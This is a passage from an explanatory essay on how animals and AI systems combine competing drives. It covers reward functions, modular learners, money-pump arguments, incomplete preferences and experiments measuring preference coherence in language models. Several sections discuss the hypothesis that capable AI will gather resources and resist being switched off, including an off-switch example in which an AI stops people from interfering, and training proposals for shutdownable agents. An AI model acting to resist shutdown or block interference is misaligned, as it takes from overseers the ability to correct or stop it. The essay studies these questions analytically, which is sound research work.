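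Some goals can't be written as one reward function even with more memory. The animal that gathered as much food as possible while keeping its average water balance at or above zero broke independence, one of the original four axioms. But a limit on an average is a strange goal for an animal, which can die of thirst on a particular day. Its score could instead be the food it gathers minus 8 for each unit of actual water shortage. The ridge, with 10 food and a shortage of 1, scores 2, and the meadow, with 4 food and no shortage, scores 4. The animal prefers the meadow, and still prefers it when a coin toss may send the animal to the riverbank instead. A heavy penalty can produce much the same caution as a constraint without breaking the axiom.

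Bowling and colleagues also set aside goals about situations that never arise. A shepherd may want a dog that would not bite even if someone attacked it. If nobody ever attacks this dog or another that would bite, the two can have identical histories, and a theory that ranks only histories can't rank one dog above the other.

The homeostatic reward meets the theorem's requirements as long as the latest step includes the body's levels before and after. So a single step-by-step reward can, in principle, cover both hunger and thirst. But the theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't show that an animal's preferences do. The three rhesus monkeys whose choices between gambles violated independence have no such reward function, unless we treat the violations as mistakes. The theorem also doesn't show that any circuit in the animal computes the reward r, which may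 exist only in an observer's description.

### The case for separate rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a reward should be a vector, a list with one number for each objective. They were responding to a proposal by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising a single reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a vector fits the way animals evolved. Natural selection favours reproduction, but most animals don't have reproduction as a goal. They have separate drives for food, water, sex and company, and reproduction follows from satisfying them.

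One argument concerns scalarisation, which combines several objectives into a single number. The simplest method is to give each objective a weight and add them up, but this can make some sensible compromises impossible to choose. In an invented example, one site offers 10 units of food and no safety, a second offers 10 units of safety and no food, and a third offers 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme sites always scores at least 5 and the compromise always scores 4, so no choice of weights can make the compromise the best option.

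Multiplying food by safety would give scores of 0, 0 and 16, so the third option would be chosen. The example is therefore an objection to weighted sums, not to using a single number as the objective. Similarly, using the logarithm divided time evenly, whereas the weighted sum gave all of it to eating.

Strict priorities are harder to represent. Suppose that safety varies continuously and that an animal values any gain in safety, however tiny, over any amount of food. No utility function can represent these preferences, as Vamplew and colleagues point out. At each level of safety the animal still prefers more food to less, so the function would have to give a larger and a smaller amount of food different values, with a gap between them. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because every value at a higher level must exceed every value at a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction,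 so every safety level would need its own fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

The proof depends on infinitely fine distinctions, which no nervous system can make. If an animal can distinguish only 11 levels of safety, from 0 to 10, and 100 levels of food, from 0 to 99, the formula 100 × safety + food exactly represents an absolute priority for safety over food. Animals also rarely behave as if they have absolute priorities, since a mouse that would give up any amount of food for the slightest reduction in danger would never leave its nest.

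Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share a signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is weak, because a single reward could give them different penalties. It could subtract 10 points for every minute an injury goes untreated, and 0.01 points for every minute of hunger, rising to 1 point per minute after a day. An animal maximising the total would deal with the injury now and look for food later. They also cite evidence that salt activates taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of blood concentration. This shows that the brain has several inputs about salt, but a rule with many inputs can have one output.

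Their best argument is that separate rewards help a learner adapt when its goals change. It can keep learning about every reward and adjust almost immediately when their importance changes, whereas a learner that receives only the total learns nothing about the parts that don't currently matter. The Dead Sea salt experiment fits this well, since the rats used what they had learned about the salt lever the first time they needed salt.

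Byrnes reached a similar idea while thinking about how to design AI. He imagines an alien removing a man's desire for admiration overnight. If the man's brain had stored only a total value for each plan, he would keep telling jokes and watching football until he learned from experience that neither was rewarding any more. If it had stored a separate prediction for each kind of reward, the plans would seem unappealing as soon as he considered them. Byrnes suggests learning the predictions separately and adding them up only to compare plans. He estimates that making 20 predictions instead of one would add a few per cent to the computation, and he now believes that the brain does roughly this. A learner that plans by imagining the results of its actions could also adjust quickly, so fast adaptation alone doesn't prove that an animal stores separate predictions.

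This largely reconciles the two sides. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe an agent with several objectives as maximising some measure of utility that captures the trade-offs it wants. An animal could learn from a vector of rewards and choose using a single utility function. Many training signals, like those found in the fruit fly, are therefore not evidence of many final goals.

### One learner or several?

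A brain might have separate learners, one that learns to get food and another that learns to get water, which share control of the body. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared this design with a single learner in a simulated world.

The world was a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. Each agent had an internal level for each resource, which began at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent saw its own levels and the nine squares around it, and could move in four directions. Staying near one resource kept that level up while the other three fell. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

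Both designs learned Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a particular action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The single learner was one neural network, which Dulberg and colleagues rewarded for reducing overall drive, using Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for reducing one deficit. It added their four Q-values for each action and usually took the action with the highest sum. The two designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

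The agents differed first in how much random exploration they needed. Dulberg and colleagues started them with random moves and reduced the randomness over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with a longer period. The modular agent, with only 1 step, did as well as the best single learners or better. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices provide exploration for the others. When the food module steers the agent to food, the water module learns about places it would not have steered the agent to. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner.

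In a second experiment, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agents' lives, far above anything the networks had encountered. On average across 50 agents of each design, the modular agents kept the other three levels steady, while the single learners did not clearly recover.

Part of the separate learners' advantage may come from the reward formula rather than from the separation. A level of 20 is 15 units from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625. With the other needs satisfied, correcting a deficit of 1 unit normally earns the single learner a reward of 1. After the change, the same correction reduces its drive from √50,626 to √50,625, which earns about 0.002, or about 450 times less. Each remaining module in the other agent still gets a reward of 1, because its formula contains only its own deficit. The two designs therefore differed in their rewards as well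 as in their number of learners. Rewarding the single learner with the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would show how much the separation itself contributes.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, extends the comparison to a variety of environments. It reports that modular agents again explored without being made to, adapted to changes in their surroundings, and still maintained their levels well as the number of needs grew. It attributes these advantages to this exploration and to each module's more efficient representation of its task. Because the agents were simulated, the findings show why evolution might favour separate learners, but not that brains have them.

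### When separate learners wait forever

Adding up the advice of separate learners can also go badly wrong. Suppose an agent stands between food on its left and water on its right. Either is worth 1, and the trial ends when it reaches one of them. It can also wait, which costs nothing except a discount of 0.9. The food learner and the water learner each have their own Q-values:

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Sum | One learner on the summed reward |
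|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The food learner values waiting at 0.9 because its estimate is based on the agent going left next. The water learner also values waiting at 0.9, but its estimate is based on the agent going right. The agent can't do both, yet the sum counts both rewards. The agent waits, faces the same sums again, and keeps waiting forever, so it gets neither food nor water. Going either way would have been better for one learner and no worse for the other. A single learner trained on the summed reward values waiting at only 0.9, because the agent can collect only one of the two rewards, so it goes left or right instead of waiting.

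This is a version of Buridan's ass with a different cause. Aristotle's hungry and thirsty man had no reason to prefer one direction, whereas this agent prefers to stand still. The case also shows that one of the four claims can hold without another, since a single number determines every action the agent takes, yet its behaviour falls far short of maximising the total reward.

In 2003, Russell and Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that combining separate Q-learners in this way leads to behaviour that is not the best for the agent as a whole. The problem can be fixed if each learner uses a rule called Sarsa, which values an action by what the agent actually does next instead of what would be best for that learner's own reward. If the agent keeps waiting, the value of waiting falls towards 0 for both learners. If the agent usually goes left, the food learner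 values waiting at 0.9 and the water learner values it at 0, for a total of 0.9. In both cases, setting off has a higher total value than waiting. Russell and Zimdars proved that with this rule the separate learners arrive at the best policy for the summed reward, so several learners, each with its own reward, can together pursue exactly one objective.

Dulberg and colleagues used Q-learning, but their agents didn't freeze. The agents had no option to stay put, and they used a discount of 0.5, at which waiting in the example above would only tie with going left or right. They could also visit one resource after another. If the agent in the example could eat, walk back and then drink, the water learner would value going left at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, bringing the sum for going left to 1.81, just above the 1.8 for waiting. Going left would beat waiting at any discount γ below 1, since 1 + γ² is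 then greater than 2γ.

An experimenter could look for this pattern by placing an animal midway between food and water and letting it visit only one of them in each trial. If its brain adds up the value estimates of separate learners, an animal that is both hungry and thirsty should hesitate longer than one that is only hungry, because thirst doubles the value of waiting but adds nothing to the value of going to the food. It should hesitate less if it can come back for the other reward. The difficulty of choosing between two equally good options could also cause hesitation, but that difficulty wouldn't depend on whether the animal can come back.

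## Judging the argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility

The simulated agent that waited forever between food and water did worse by its own standards than it needed to. According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, any agent without a utility function risks losses of this kind, so a capable agent will end up behaving as if it had one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. It has three steps:

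1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse by its own preferences than another it could have taken.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents act as if they maximise expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that such agents will gather resources and resist being switched off, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. If the argument works, an intelligent system should outgrow competing drives.

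The first premise is right about preferences that form a circle. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a penny for each swap and end up where she started, three pennies poorer. But conflicting drives may just leave the agent with no preference instead of circular preferences.

### A money pump for two drives

Suppose an animal has a food drive and a safety drive that each score every option. Option A scores 5 for food and 1 for safety, written (5, 1). Option A− is slightly worse at (4, 1), and option B is (1, 5). The animal prefers one option to another only if at least one drive favours it and neither opposes it. It therefore prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

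Like the earlier animal whose drives could each veto a change, this animal has incomplete preferences, which no utility function can represent. An animal that was indifferent between A and B would choose A as soon as A improved at all, but this one would still have no preference between them if A improved to (6, 1).

Now suppose the animal may accept any swap on which its drives disagree.

1. It has A, and a trader offers it B. Its drives disagree, so it may swap.
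2. It now has B, and the trader offers it A−. Its drives disagree again, so it may swap again.

The animal has gone from (5, 1) to (4, 1), losing food and gaining no safety. If it decides each swap by tossing a coin, it will make both swaps a quarter of the time. The trader can repeat the trick only until the animal has (2, 1), because the animal would never give up B for (1, 1), which offers no more food and less safety. If food is traded in whole units, the animal can therefore lose at most three.

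In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an animal can avoid this loss without completing its preferences. Its preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. It only needs a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A when it swapped A for B, so it must now keep B rather than take A−, which is worse than A. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−. The gap also remains, since an animal that had never turned down A could still choose either B or A−.

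Another kind of pump makes the animal miss an improvement. The trader offers B in exchange for A, and then offers A+, worth (6, 1), in exchange for B. An animal that swaps only for something it prefers will refuse the first offer and keep A, although it could have had A+. To avoid this, it has to look ahead. A broader version of Thornley's rule requires it to make the first swap if it knows the second offer will follow.

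For this defence, Thornley assumes that the animal knows which offers it will get, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. It will then move on to a later choice only if that choice includes an option no worse than what it is giving up. If another of the later options is better than that one, transitivity guarantees that it is also no worse than what the animal gave up. The animal can therefore always follow the rule without rejecting something it prefers. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal choice rule that protects such agents from every money pump that their preferences would otherwise force them through.

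The assumption of transitivity matters because someone with circular preferences can follow Thornley's rule only by refusing something she prefers. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both incomplete and intransitive preferences in its choice experiments, and notes that theories usually allow only one of the two. Thornley's reply protects agents with incomplete preferences, but real choosers may have circular preferences too.

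### Do any theorems support the first premise?

People often present the first premise as a mathematical result. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but doesn't show what happens to an agent with other preferences. Dutch book arguments describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

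Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain English summary need not list them all. He also offered his own small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between two states of the world, and nobody can get it to pay for a series of swaps that returns it to the state it started in. Then it cannot prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, because it would pay for each swap and end up back at A.

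Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. As Shah had noted, an agent with a price for every swap has complete preferences from the start. Thornley also argued that leaving out completeness was not a harmless simplification, because the argument is supposed to show that capable agents will have complete preferences. They eventually agreed on the mathematics. Shah thinks these theorems can't establish that AI is dangerous without a separate argument that it will pursue goals, though he thinks plausible arguments for that exist.

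A simple tie-breaking rule could fill the gaps, but the choice of rule can matter a great deal because a gap can be very wide. The animal with two drives has no preference between (1, 5) and (100, 1), so it would behave very differently under a rule that favoured food than under one that favoured safety. The choice of rule would make little difference if the agent were nearly indifferent between the options.

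### Drives as a committee

An animal that swaps only when the swap is worse for neither drive is like a committee whose members each have a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that don't run in circles. Each member, or "subagent", maximises its own utility function. The committee needs enough members that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. The animal with two drives needs two members, and any finite set of options needs only a finite number.

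Wentworth suggests that human behaviour is close to that of such a committee. He bets that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal something more like several negotiating optimisers than a single one. But even if a committee can represent someone's preferences, her brain doesn't have to contain one, just as it doesn't have to contain a utility function. Real drives also don't seem to have vetoes. In mice tested by Betley's laboratory, strong enough artificial hunger overcame the fear of a predator.

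Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that its members can gain by making contracts that complete their shared preferences. They use the example of two people choosing a pizza. The same scores can represent two drives choosing where an animal spends its day:

| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow | 1 | 2 |
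| Thicket | 2 | 3 |
| Clearing | 3 | 1 |

Both drives rank the thicket above the hollow, but the safety drive ranks the clearing last and the food drive ranks it first. Suppose the animal wakes in the hollow on 50 days out of 100 and in the clearing on the other 50. On 20 of the hollow days it has a chance to move to the clearing, and on every clearing day it has a chance to move to the thicket. It can move only once a day. The safety drive blocks any move to the clearing and the food drive blocks any move out of it, so the animal always stays where it is.

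| Arrangement | Days in hollow | Days in clearing | Days in thicket | Total food | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drives keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 30 | 20 | 50 | 190 | 230 |
| Safety gives up its veto; food gives up its veto 40% of the time | 30 | 50 | 20 | 220 | 170 |

If both drives give up their vetoes completely, the food drive loses 10 units. The random arrangement benefits both drives because it replaces 20 days in the hollow with 20 in the thicket, without changing the number of days in the clearing. The animal now acts as if a unit of food were worth two units of safety. On that scale the hollow is worth 4 and the thicket and the clearing are worth 7 each, so it makes sense to leave the hollow whenever possible and to choose between the other two at random.

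Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because an agent with them can benefit from committing to more complete ones. They present this as a sketch that needs more work. One problem they list is that their agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make contracts.

Thornley's reply focuses on that short-sightedness. *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any swap that is immediately worse for one member. An agent that looks ahead can go through the clearing to reach the thicket without a contract, provided both moves are available. A short-sighted agent won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

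This leaves the case in which something else shapes a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution, and the process that trains a neural network. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete such an agent's preferences, but shows that the benefit depends on which opportunities are common. Suppose that half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is:

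0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

Completing its preferences can't change this. But if the first situation occurs 60% of the time instead, always choosing B reduces the chance of missing an improvement to 40%.

Another consequence of looking ahead supports Wentworth and Lorell's argument. If an agent can choose randomly between plans, every plan that no other plan dominates maximises some weighted sum of the drives' expected totals. In the example above, the random arrangement maximises 2 × food + safety, scoring 610 compared with 550 when both drives keep their vetoes. Once an agent with incomplete preferences has chosen an undominated plan for its whole life, it will therefore act as if it had a utility function, even though its preferences didn't determine which plan to choose.

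Participants in the discussion of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* use the term "trammelling" for a related worry, that an agent with incomplete preferences may still end up acting as if they were complete. One objection in that discussion concerns an AI with an off switch. The AI's preferences may permit both a plan in which someone presses the switch and a plan in which nobody does. But if it chooses the second plan, it may stop people from interfering. Its behaviour after choosing matters more for safety than the fact that it could have chosen differently.

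### Which parts of the argument survive?

Examining the argument in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the claims that each of the four axioms has a money pump that works against agents who violate it, that advanced AI will avoid money pumps, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour.

The first claim fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Someone who refuses to accept any risk of a disaster will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and also a penny to remove a 0.01% risk. This may be unwise, but she gets something for her money each time, so she isn't guaranteed to lose. Bales accepts the money pumps for the other three axioms, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson set out in a 2022 book. Thornley doesn't, and he points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness.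 If Thornley is right that agents can safely have incomplete preferences, those arguments don't apply to agents that have them, although circular preferences remain exploitable.

Bales's first reason for doubting the second claim is that some organisations succeed despite being exploitable in principle. Suppose three members of a company board rank three proposals from best to worst: Alice ranks them X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competition, but many boards still vote by majority. So a procedure that allows circular preferences can survive competition, though this doesn't show that boards often lose money because of such preferences.

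He then considers whether avoiding money pumps is worth the effort. It helps only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the means to do so. Even then, the exploiter could use lies or threats, which also work on utility maximisers. The effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into other abilities, and calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world takes an impractical amount of computation.

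An agent that tries to make its preferences consistent may also dislike the result. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

The third claim fails because any behaviour fits some utility function. To make predictions, we need evidence about which outcomes have high utility for the agent. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar difficulty for the prediction that AI will resist being switched off. Staying on may help with one of an AI's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. We would need to know how the AI balances its goals to predict whether it will resist.

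Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, namely that development may push AI systems towards behaving more like utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet or where being exploited would lose them a lot. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect that they will become full utility maximisers or end up with any particular utility function.

### Giving AI incomplete preferences on purpose

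Economists have long doubted completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The food and safety scores in the examples above form a simple family of two such functions.

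In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using incomplete preferences to make AI safer. A system that prefers to stay on has a reason to resist being switched off, so Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer ten productive hours to ten idle ones, but would have no preference between ten productive hours and twenty. Thornley argues that it could still maximise expected utility in a restricted way that ignores how likely each length is.

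Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026, as Thorstad describes. They trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds where pressing a button made the game last longer. The reward encouraged the agents to make short and long games equally likely. Cullen and colleagues measured this with a score called neutrality:

neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a game of the same length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both, so training can produce this kind of gap, at least in very simple worlds.

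Thorstad objects that an agent can have a perfect usefulness score and still collect fewer coins than it could have. Suppose the most an agent can collect is one coin in a short game and nine in a long one. An agent that always makes the game longer gets nine coins, while a neutral agent, which is equally likely to play either game, gets five on average. Both have perfect usefulness scores, and the gap between them grows as the long game offers more coins.

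Collecting fewer coins doesn't make the neutral agent's strategy dominated, because the agent has no preference between one coin in a short game and nine in a long one. The loss falls on the designer, who wants coins. Training for total coins would therefore tend to remove the gap in the agent's preferences, even if nobody could exploit it. The money-pump argument leaves out this pressure, which comes from the designer's standard for judging the agent, not from the agent's own preferences.

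Human preferences may be incomplete too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses how language models are commonly trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Someone who can't compare two answers still has to choose one, and may choose the other next time. A system designed as though her preferences were complete will treat the reversal as a mistake. An experimenter who forces an animal to choose between food and safety could misinterpret its reversals in the same way.

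A definition of coherence can also fail to distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from a mistake. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive. By that definition, an agent with a deliberate gap is incoherent even if it follows a rule that protects it from every money pump.

### How much pressure is there to unify a bundle of drives?

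In nature, an animal can lose out by switching back and forth between needs even if nobody is trying to exploit it. But it can avoid most of this loss without ranking its options if it tends to continue its current activity, as the hungry and thirsty mice did at their two spouts.

Learning can remove some dominated strategies without comparing drives. Swapping A for B and then B for A− lowers the food score from 5 to 4 and leaves the safety score where it started, so a learner that tracked only food could discover that the sequence was bad. But the animal can't learn this way whether A is better than B. Learning separately for each drive can also fail, as it did for the agent that waited forever.

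Natural selection can favour a particular exchange rate between food and safety because it selects every drive by its effect on survival and reproduction. If two animals differ only in how much danger they accept for food, the one with the better trade-off will tend to leave more offspring. The argument from dominated strategies cannot establish that one exchange rate is better than another.

The strength of this pressure depends on how often an inconsistency matters and how much the animal loses when it does. If an inconsistency loses an animal one unit of food on one choice in 50, removing it saves an average of 0.02 units per choice. A brain mechanism that uses more than that to run would leave the animal worse off. We should therefore expect animals to be most consistent about common choices with quick results, and less consistent about rare or unfamiliar ones.

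The evidence from animals broadly fits this. The two rhesus monkeys with months of practice at choosing between drinks were very consistent, whereas the wild gray jays fetching raisins were not. A trader could exploit the jays' inconsistency, but wild jays are unlikely to face that kind of exploitation. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the species and the tasks differed, and neither experiment tested whether animals trade off very different drives consistently.

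AI systems may face stronger pressure to choose consistently than jays do. Developers can train them on one performance score, and people can test many identical copies of a system to find a sequence of offers that exploits it. But this pressure, too, is strongest in situations that come up during training or that people try to exploit.

An agent that thinks about its own conflicts has some reason to unify its drives. Suppose a woman stays up an hour later one night to save $5, and on another night pays $50 for an extra hour of sleep. If she reversed both decisions, she would get the same amount of sleep and have $45 more. She can see this without knowing the true value of sleep, as long as she notices that she traded sleep for money at two different rates when nothing relevant had changed between the nights.

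But noticing the inconsistency doesn't tell her which exchange rate to use. The animal that chose between the hollow, the thicket and the clearing has a similar problem. Both drives do at least as well as before if the food drive gives up its veto anywhere between 20% and 80% of the time. The food drive does best at 20% and the safety drive at 80%, and neither drive's scores determine which percentage to use.

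Some conflicts between drives are also poorly suited to a contract. The totals in that example assume that the animal survives all 100 days. If a predator kills it in the clearing on the third day, it will have no later days in the thicket to make up for the risk. An agent may therefore have good reason to make firm trade-offs between food and comfort while keeping a veto on anything that could kill it.

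An agent also shouldn't fix the weights of its drives permanently. An animal that set them after a large meal would give food too little weight when it was starving. It would do better to commit to a rule that takes its bodily state into account, as Keramati and Gutkin's reward formula does. Its drives could then keep changing in strength from hour to hour, even if it had resolved every conflict between them that left it worse off.

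## Measuring how coherent the preferences of AI models are

Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can make thousands of choices in a short time, so researchers can give it the kinds of consistency tests that take months with monkeys or jays. The results so far seem to conflict. Some researchers find that more capable models are more coherent, while others find no trend or the reverse. Much of the conflict arises because they measure different things.

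### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* studies 23 models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. The procedure has four steps.

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B".
2. Ask ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times. The share of the 20 answers that favours an outcome measures how strongly the model prefers it.
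3. Find the utilities that best reproduce these shares.
4. Use the utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs left out of step 3.

Step 3 allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

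where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a distance into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The researchers don't need to ask about all 124,750 possible pairs. By default they use about 9,000, and they pick the pairs that are likely to be most informative.

*Utility Engineering* reports that the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy generally rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle.

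The researchers also offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility of each gamble, inferred from the model's choices, with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). This part of the study comes closest to testing expected utility, but a small average gap doesn't rule out particular violations of independence like those found in rhesus monkeys.

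The results are good evidence that the larger models' answers follow a fairly stable ranking. They are weaker evidence of completeness, which the researchers measured by how decisively a model chose. Because the researchers swap the order of the outcomes halfway through the 20 trials, a model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome 10 times. An exactly indifferent model would get about the same score, and a model with a gap in its preferences might too. You can't tell these cases apart by asking a model to choose between two fixed options.

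The researchers also found that a simple statistical tool could recover the fitted utilities from the internal activity of larger models. As with the "goal dimension" in the brains of hungry and thirsty mice, this shows that the activity contains the information but doesn't show that the information determines the choice.

### Making models act on their choices

A model faces no consequences for saying that it would like a parrot. *Utility Engineering* partly addresses this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so only 36.6% of the time. Like the answer about the parrot, these answers are still only words about an imaginary situation.

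Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and answered the one it preferred from each pair. The 200 questions, most of them from the website Quora, fell into ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. In another experiment, the models chose between work tasks from nine industries and started on the one they chose. The researchers cut them off without warning after 300 tokens, or word fragments.

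The models' choices were far from random. For instance, they were more likely to pick the shorter of two versions of a task when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues argue that saving effort can't explain this, because they compared tasks that required the same amount of output.

Cycles also became rarer as capability increased. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability score and its rate of cycles was −0.67. But many of the models favoured an option because of its position. Llama 3.3 70B had a 257-fold preference for whichever work task came first. The order was random, so a model that always chose the first option would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three, the same rate as choosing at random.

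When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60 across 14 models. The rank correlation was −0.43, which could be chance. On the work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if we want to know whether someone could exploit a model by controlling the order of its options. But we learn little about how a model values the tasks from a cycle caused by the order of the options, and the evidence that capability affects the coherence of those values is modest.

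Reasoning may also explain part of the trend. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those models had much smaller position biases on average, perhaps because they consider both options more fully. The six least capable models in the study answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason. With only 20 models, it is hard to tell whether general capability or reasoning made cycles rarer.

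### Making one option better

A utility function that predicts choices among 500 fixed outcomes may fail when one of them changes. Someone who prefers a generator to a bicycle should also prefer a better generator to the same bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models meet this condition.

The researchers took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and used a model to write seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. They call each set of seven a ladder. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders as needing revision, and another model then checked whether the order of the steps was clear in 146 ladders. The researchers kept the 100 that passed. They compared each version with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, using 20 trials per pair, ten in each order.

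For each ladder and fixed statement, this gives a curve with seven points. The curve passes if the number of wins never falls from one step to the next. In the invented examples below, a generator that gets better at each step is compared with a bicycle or, in the last row, a paper clip.

| Wins out of 20 | Worst | 2 | 3 | Original | 5 | 6 | Best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
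| One small dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Passes |

A model's coherence score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass. The test is strict enough that the curve in the second row fails, even though the closest curve that never falls, which has 9.5 wins at both the fourth and fifth steps, accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the data. The models averaged 93% on this looser measure of fit, but on average only 59.5% of their curves passed the test.

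Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. The three versions of GPT-5.4 are ordered from smallest to largest.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

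The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scored highest in its family, whether or not it reasoned. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models, with the largest gain in the smallest model, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

When choosing between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so their failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. A model that fails can therefore have circular preferences, such as preferring the good generator to the mediocre one, the mediocre one to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the good generator.

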